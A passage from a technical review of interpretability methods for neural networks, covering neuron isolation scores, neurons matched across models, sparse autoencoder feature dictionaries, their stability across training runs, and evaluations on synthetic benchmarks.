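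| Selection method | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The last column shows how well GPT2-1.5B predicted new JavaScript code after further training on the selected functions, with lower values being better. The functions selected using the Rosetta Neuron were almost as useful for training as the correctly labelled set. This result measures how useful the neuron is for filtering data, while the F1 score is the result relevant to isolation.

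If we treat the selection as a yes-or-no readout, an F1 of 0.98 corresponds to a squared correlation of about 0.96 with the JavaScript label, which gives an isolation score of about 23. But that score applies to whole JavaScript functions, which have about 276 tokens on average, and averaging over those tokens removes much of the interference. If the interference were independent from token to token, a neuron with a score of only 1 on single tokens could reach 276 on whole functions.

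The comparison is also very small, with one neuron of each type and only six languages. The non-Rosetta neuron also responded to PHP and other web code, and did barely better than random selection. The experiment shows that a matched neuron can be an excellent detector of a named feature, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Estimating the scores from three or four models

The correlation formula can also be used in reverse to estimate isolation scores without labels. If both scores are equal, then ρ = s/(1 + s), so

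s = ρ/(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.9 between two neurons, both of which contain noise, gives a score of 9. When a neuron is compared with a label, only the neuron contains noise, so the same score requires ρ² = 0.9.

If the two neurons' scores differ, their correlation gives only the product of their shares, q q′ = ρ². Neither share can exceed 1, so each must be at least ρ². A correlation of 0.6 could come from two neurons with scores of 1.5, or from a perfect neuron and one with a score of 0.56.

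A third model removes this ambiguity. Let ρ₁₂ be the correlation between the matched neurons in models 1 and 2, and so on. Since ρ₁₂ = √(q₁q₂), ρ₁₃ = √(q₁q₃) and ρ₂₃ = √(q₂q₃),

q₁ = ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃.

The other two shares follow in the same way. For example, correlations of ρ₁₂ = 0.85, ρ₁₃ = 0.67 and ρ₂₃ = 0.63 give shares of about 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which correspond to scores of 9, 4 and 1. Some combinations of correlations are impossible under the assumptions. If ρ₁₂ and ρ₁₃ were both 0.8 and ρ₂₃ were 0.5, the first neuron's share would be 1.28, so the neurons could not have only one feature in common.

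Results from the models Gurnee and colleagues trained suggest that unequal scores are worth correcting for, even when the models differ only in random seed. On average, a universal neuron's best correlation was 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Suppose a neuron has correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with its counterparts in two other models. The ratio of the counterparts' shares is then (0.6/0.7)², or 0.73. If the first counterpart has a score of 4, the second scores 1.4.

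With four models, we can test whether one shared signal explains all six correlations. If it does,

ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃,

because each product equals the square root of q₁q₂q₃q₄. Suppose dice accounts for half of the variance of one neuron in each model. The table shows what happens if cards accounts for another quarter of the variance in some or all of these neurons. The remaining variance is independent.

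| Neurons that also carry cards | Correlations | The three products | Estimated share of dice in model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Those in models 1 and 2 | ρ₁₂ = 0.75, others 0.5 | 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the models used |
| All four | All 0.75 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.75 |

The test detects the mixture in the second row but not in the third, where every model mixes dice and cards in the same proportions and the mixture behaves exactly like a single feature. The estimated score there is 3, although the score for dice is 1. A fifth model wouldn't help if it mixed them the same way. This is a special case of the problem with shared rotations.

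If the proportions differ between models, the products generally differ too. The test is therefore more convincing for models with different architectures and training data than for several runs of the same model. Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 each include a model with about 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, so one could apply the test to four families at nearly the same size.

Passing the test would show that the matched neurons share a signal and how much of each neuron's variance it explains. Identifying that signal as one feature would still require labels, or text in which the suspected components occur separately. This check is especially important when features are correlated. If one model has a pure dice neuron, another has a pure cards neuron, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the neurons do too, even though they represent different things.

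### Neurons or learned directions

Because universal neurons are scarce, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Later studies have compared neurons with the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, and their conclusions differ depending on the comparison.

The case for neurons comes mainly from studies of what a network uses. In the verb experiment by Arora and colleagues, MLP neurons did about as well as the entries of sparse autoencoders. Neurons had done worse in earlier studies partly because those studies used the MLP's outputs instead of the neurons themselves. They also estimated each unit's effect with Integrated Gradients, which can be inaccurate in deep networks. Replacing nonlinear steps with linear approximations closed the remaining gap.

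Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large estimated effects and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

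These experiments show that some neurons have specific and predictable effects. Neurons could have such effects even if they didn't recur in other models and even if some features had no neuron of their own. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete explanation still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The case for learned directions comes from comparing models. If two networks store the same features but mix them differently, their individual neurons will correlate poorly. Longon and colleagues calculate that a neuron that represents one feature and a neuron that mixes three equally have a correlation of at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, which matches the correlation formula with shares of 1 and 1/3.

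They tested this idea on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and checked whether the learned entries matched across the pair better than the original coordinates did. In a vision transformer, the entries matched better in both layers tested. In ResNet50, an older type of network, they matched better in a deep layer but worse in a middle one.

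The transformer comparison used the outputs of MLP blocks, which have no privileged basis, so poor matches there are weak evidence about MLP neurons. The ResNet50 layers are a fairer test because they feed directly into a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The results for those layers were mixed.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports a similar advantage for learned directions across a range of pretrained models. Linear regression usually predicted one model's activations better from the entries of a sparse autoencoder trained on another model than from that other model's raw activations. The paper presents this as evidence that each network arranges its features across neurons in its own way.

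That interpretation supports the Rosetta correlation formula's assumption of independent interference, and it implies that matched neurons reveal only a minority of the features two models share. But better predictions don't show that the learned directions are the networks' own features. The autoencoder's nonlinearity could help the regression by itself. Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with random weights to control for the added dimensions and sparsity, but they concede that a trained autoencoder might still improve the match by constructing new representations instead of separating features already in the network.

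## Can a learned dictionary stand in for the unknown features?

Matching neurons across models mostly reveals features that dominate a neuron. Measuring how isolated the other features are requires estimates of their directions and values, which sparse autoencoders provide. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the original aim of learning a dictionary with an entry pointing in nearly the same direction as each of the network's features. If autoencoders achieved this, researchers could use the entries in the formulas for capacity and the isolation score.

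### How a sparse autoencoder estimates features

A sparse autoencoder has D entries, usually many more than the layer has neurons. Its encoder computes a value ẑ_r for each entry from the activation vector h. Its decoder then adds up the entries' directions d_r, weighted by those values:

ẑ = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Σ_r ẑ_r d_r + c.

Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions, while the network under study stays fixed. No labels are needed. In the original design, training minimizes the average over many activation vectors of

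|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_r ẑ_r.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activation, so the autoencoder learns to use few entries at a time. The constant λ controls the balance.

The penalty also distorts the values. Suppose that only the dice feature is present, with value a, and that the dictionary contains its exact direction, scaled to length 1. The loss is then (a − ẑ)² + λẑ, which is smallest at ẑ = a − λ/2. The estimate is therefore too low by λ/2, unless a is below λ/2, in which case the autoencoder misses the feature.

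Newer designs limit the number of active entries in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest values on each input, and BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest values across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold below which an entry stays at zero. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, so their first entries are trained to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

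The best readout for a feature can differ from the feature's direction, so an ideal encoder would learn the readout and an ideal decoder would learn the direction. Capacity depends on the decoder's directions, while a test of whether an entry detects dice depends on the encoder.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use an autoencoder's activations to measure how much superposition a layer contains. They add up each entry's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives entry r a share p_r. From the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ_r p_r log p_r, they calculate

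F = e^H and ψ = F/N.

They call F the number of effective features, and ψ is the number of effective features per neuron.

If four entries in a layer with two neurons each have a quarter of the activation, H = log 4, so F = 4 and ψ = 2. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H = 0.94, so F is about 2.56 and ψ about 1.28. Entries that are rarely or weakly active therefore count for less. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species.

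The formula doesn't guarantee that a ψ above 1 indicates superposition. Bereska and colleagues read it that way because they interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But if two features each have their own neuron and the dictionary describes each with two entries, equal shares give a ψ of 2 without any superposition. The ratio can also be below 1 when features are in superposition. If the four features with unequal shares were stored in three neurons, ψ would be 0.85, even though four directions in three dimensions must overlap.

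ψ doesn't measure isolation either. It is a single number for the whole layer, so it can't show whether dice is better isolated than poetry, and it doesn't use the directions of the entries. If dice and poetry are equally active in a layer with two neurons, ψ is 1 whatever the angle between their directions. But if those directions have equal length, the capacity of each feature is 1 when they are perpendicular and 0.67 when they are 45 degrees apart.

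### How the measure performed in tests

Bereska and colleagues first tested the measure on 100 toy autoencoders, each compressing 20 features into 5 dimensions. They trained sparse autoencoders with 40 entries on the activations and compared ψ with reference values calculated from the toy networks' weights. The correlation was 0.94, which shows that the measure can rank networks by degree of superposition, but a high correlation doesn't show that the values are accurate.

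Dictionary size would be a serious problem for the measure if a larger dictionary always found more features. Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the width of the layer in a network with 64 hidden neurons. With λ at 0.1 or 1, F eventually stopped increasing as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept increasing, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into ever finer pieces. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features. They recommend using the measure only to compare networks analyzed with the same settings.

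They then applied it in four other settings:

- Transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences never exceeded a ψ of 1. When the researchers compressed them further, the models failed instead of using superposition. Bereska and colleagues think this is because the features in these tasks are not sparse.
- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half. A possible reason is that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features.
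- In a network learning addition modulo 53, F fell sharply when the network began to solve problems it had not seen, a delayed transition known as grokking. This result comes from a single random seed.
- In the language model Pythia-70M, F was highest in an early MLP. The text gives 5,600 effective features for it and a figure caption gives 10,000, which would be 11 or 20 times the 512 dimensions of the MLP's output.

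The sequence-task result is the most informative because it links ψ to a limit on what the network can do. The other results show that F changes in plausible ways, but there is no independent count of features to compare it with.

### The dispute over adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an attacker can exploit interference between features. If so, adversarial training, which includes such examples in the training data, should reduce superposition.

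Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increases F, the number of effective features, instead of reducing it. In image classifiers trained to distinguish two classes, F as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60 percent. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. They propose that a network with spare capacity adds features for defense, while one without it has to discard features.

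*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports only reductions in superposition from adversarial training. Toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions represented fewer features after adversarial training at all four sparsity levels tested. In a second experiment, where 30 features had large values and 70 had small ones, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 small-valued features at every sparsity level, even where ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards features that are easy to disrupt, leaving fewer to share the dimensions.

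The design of the second experiment made this outcome likely. The attack could move an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 for these data. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm them. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels within the range where adversarial training consistently makes a model drop more features.

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because an autoencoder with 100 given features can only keep or drop them, while a classifier can learn new ones. The measures also differ. Elimadi's is the total squared length of the known feature directions divided by the number of dimensions, so it falls when a model drops features. F depends on how evenly activation is spread, so in the example with four entries it would rise from 2.56 to 4 if the shares became equal, even with no new features. The rises that Bereska and colleagues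 found could therefore come from new features, a more even use of old ones, or a change in how the autoencoder divides them.

### Putting learned directions into the formulas

To calculate isolation for one dictionary entry, a researcher would first need its loadings. If g_r is the standard deviation of ẑ_r over the data and d_r has length 1, the definitions give

w_r = g_r d_r.

These columns can go directly into the capacity formula. For the isolation score, the part of each neuron's variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can replace the assumed noise floor. But the score is meaningful only for autoencoders trained on the MLP's neurons, and many are trained on the residual stream or the MLP's output instead.

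A result from Bereska and colleagues shows why the factor g_r matters. Their measure, based on the total squared length of the feature directions per dimension, worked almost perfectly on the toy networks' own weights. On the weights of their sparse autoencoders, it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which changes the size of the weights. The length of a decoder direction has to be scaled by how much the entry's activation varies before it can be used as a loading.

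Even with correct scaling, the results would depend on the dictionary. Because of the capacity budget, the average capacity in a dictionary 32 times as wide as the layer is at most 1/32, and doubling the dictionary halves this limit. The capacity of one common feature may change much less, because many of the entries added in a larger dictionary are rarely active and contribute little variance.

Feature splitting also changes individual capacities, even though the network stays the same. Suppose the dice feature has capacity 1 and the dictionary replaces it with two equally common entries, "dice in board games" and "dice in casinos", that point in the same direction. Each has about half of the variance, so its capacity under the formula is ½. With k equal fragments, each has capacity 1/k. The isolation score also falls. If a single neuron represents only dice and the feature scores 10, each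 of the two fragments scores about 0.83, the same as after a 45-degree rotation.

Absorption is a related problem that arises when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "golden retriever" along perpendicular directions of equal length. A passage about golden retrievers contains both features, so an accurate dictionary would activate two entries. The autoencoder can instead activate only its golden retriever entry if that entry points along the sum of both directions. If half of all dog passages are about golden retrievers and both features are rare, the formula gives capacities of about 0.5 for the dog entry and 0.8 for the golden retriever entry. Both true features have capacity 1 under the definition, which ignores their correlation.

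Other errors make features look too isolated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *SynthSAEBench* that a dictionary with fewer entries than the network has features does best by mixing correlated features into one entry, which they call hedging. If dice and cards have directions of equal length 45 degrees apart, and nothing else overlaps with them, each has a capacity of 0.67, but a single entry for both would have a capacity of 1. Since some errors raise measured capacity and others lower it, no single correction factor can remove them.

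### Do training runs agree?

If dictionary entries were the network's features, training the autoencoder again from different random weights should produce the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often does not. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 entries shared only 30 percent of them when trained from different random weights. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than ReLU autoencoders with the original penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

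*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer by estimating the probability that an entry similar to each one in the dictionary would reappear in an independent training run. The stable entries carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, different runs found the same low-dimensional subspace but different directions within it.

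This would matter less for measuring isolation than the figure of 30 percent suggests. With Ivanov and colleagues' version of the formula, a researcher can calculate the capacity of one uncorrelated feature without knowing the others. Two runs that agree on the dice entry would therefore give it the same capacity, even if their other entries differed. They would also give it the same isolation score if the researcher used the measured variance of each neuron.

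For unstable entries that share a reproducible subspace, one could measure the isolation of the whole subspace, using the matrix measure for multidimensional features. But stable entries are not a random sample of the layer's features. If they are more common or more important than the rest, their average isolation may be higher. Different runs can also produce the same split or absorbed entries.

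Bereska and colleagues note another problem: a broad entry may split into specific ones in a wider dictionary, and it is unclear whether the wider dictionary discovers these features or creates them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025), who argue that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning one correct set of parts. Features may instead have levels of detail, as "dog" and "golden retriever" do, so several dictionaries could be right at once. In that case, the capacity of dice would have no single value, and a researcher would have to report the level of detail along with the number.

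Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, showed that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable entries in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. These entries need not be wrong, because an untrained transformer still gives different words different activation vectors, so one of its directions may respond reliably to the word "dice". But if such entries look like those from a trained network, an entry's interpretability is poor evidence that it corresponds to something the network learned.

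### Directions that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual evaluations of sparse autoencoders depend on learning the right directions. They trained several types of autoencoder, each with 73,728 dictionary entries, on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained versions whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, versions with fixed random decoder directions, and versions with a fixed random encoder.

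The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active entries. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. Probing measures how accurately one or five entries identify a labelled concept, such as a profession. Causal editing is the RAVEL score, the average of Cause and Iso.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
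|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model describe each of 200 dictionary entries based on the texts that activated the entry most, and then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

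No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test, and the scores differ more than they first appear to. Probing and editing scores both start from 0.5, which for probing is the accuracy of guessing, and editing with fixed random directions scored only 0.55. Across all the comparisons with three random seeds, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction every time and at single-entry probing and editing about two thirds of the time.

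Some of the tests are also too imprecise to detect small differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the standard evaluations with different random seeds on a fixed autoencoder from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For probing with one entry, a difference between two single runs had to exceed 0.035 to be reliable, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 would be inconclusive in a single comparison. With five entries, the threshold was only 0.012, and the trained autoencoder was clearly ahead of the one whose directions stayed near random. Chanin also found that scores on two other common tests could fall as training progressed, so those tests are poor evidence for or against a dictionary.

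The most important reply is that the restricted autoencoder could learn a good deal about the features even if its directions are "near random". A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted autoencoder has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a weaker alignment may be enough to do well on these tests.

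Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with such a feature, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial alignment is evidently enough for these tests. The encoder was also free to learn, so an entry could respond to the right passages even though its decoder direction was mostly random. The tests therefore barely check the decoder directions, which are needed to measure overlaps and capacity.

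Ordinary training may have a similar problem. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after 10 percent of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.82, near its final value of 0.86. Capacities calculated at that stage would partly measure the overlaps between random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

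### Tests with known features

With synthetic data, researchers can compare learned directions with the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of entries and average number of active entries.

When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its restricted versions again scored close to the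 fully trained one. Although TopK recovered the most features, Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent across seeds.

This test is unusually hard because of interference between features. If the features have random directions and similar values, the squared interference in a readout is roughly the number of other active features divided by the number of dimensions. Here that is about 0.2, compared with a squared signal of 1. But the features are independent, which makes the test easier than real data in one way, so the recovery rates can't be applied directly to language models.

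Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger benchmark, SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. By the same estimate, its squared interference is about 0.04. It adds correlations and hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 entries, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features. Such a dictionary can have a separate entry for at most a quarter of the features.

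The researchers matched each dictionary entry to the feature with the closest direction and checked whether the two were active on the same inputs. Matryoshka autoencoders did best among the autoencoders, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97, so a linear readout could recover information that the autoencoders missed. Nonlinear features can't explain this failure, because the benchmark constructs its activations as sums of fixed directions.

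Accurate reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had recovered the true features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active entries one at a time, explained the most variance but were poor at recovering features. With fewer dimensions and larger overlaps, they explained even more of the variance, but their entries matched the true features less well. Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection.

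A good match for each direction still wouldn't guarantee accurate overlaps. The recovery scores in both benchmarks compare one learned direction with one true direction, not the angle between two learned directions with the angle between the corresponding true ones. Suppose that dice and cards have perpendicular directions of length 1, but each learned entry contains some of the other feature:

d_1 = 0.9 w_1 + 0.44 w_2 and d_2 = 0.44 w_1 + 0.9 w_2.

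Each of the two entries has a cosine of 0.9 with its feature, which most researchers would call a successful recovery. But the cosine between the entries is 0.78, although the true features don't overlap. If both entries vary equally, each has a capacity of 0.62 instead of 1. If each entry had a cosine of 0.8 with its feature, the cosine between the entries could be as high as 0.96. Hedging tends to produce this kind of error because it mixes features that occur together.

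Random errors would distort the capacities much less, since two random directions in 768 dimensions hardly overlap. The average match therefore can't show how accurate the capacities are unless we also know the kind of error. SynthSAEBench provides the true directions and values, so a researcher could calculate each feature's true capacity and compare it with that of the matching dictionary entry.
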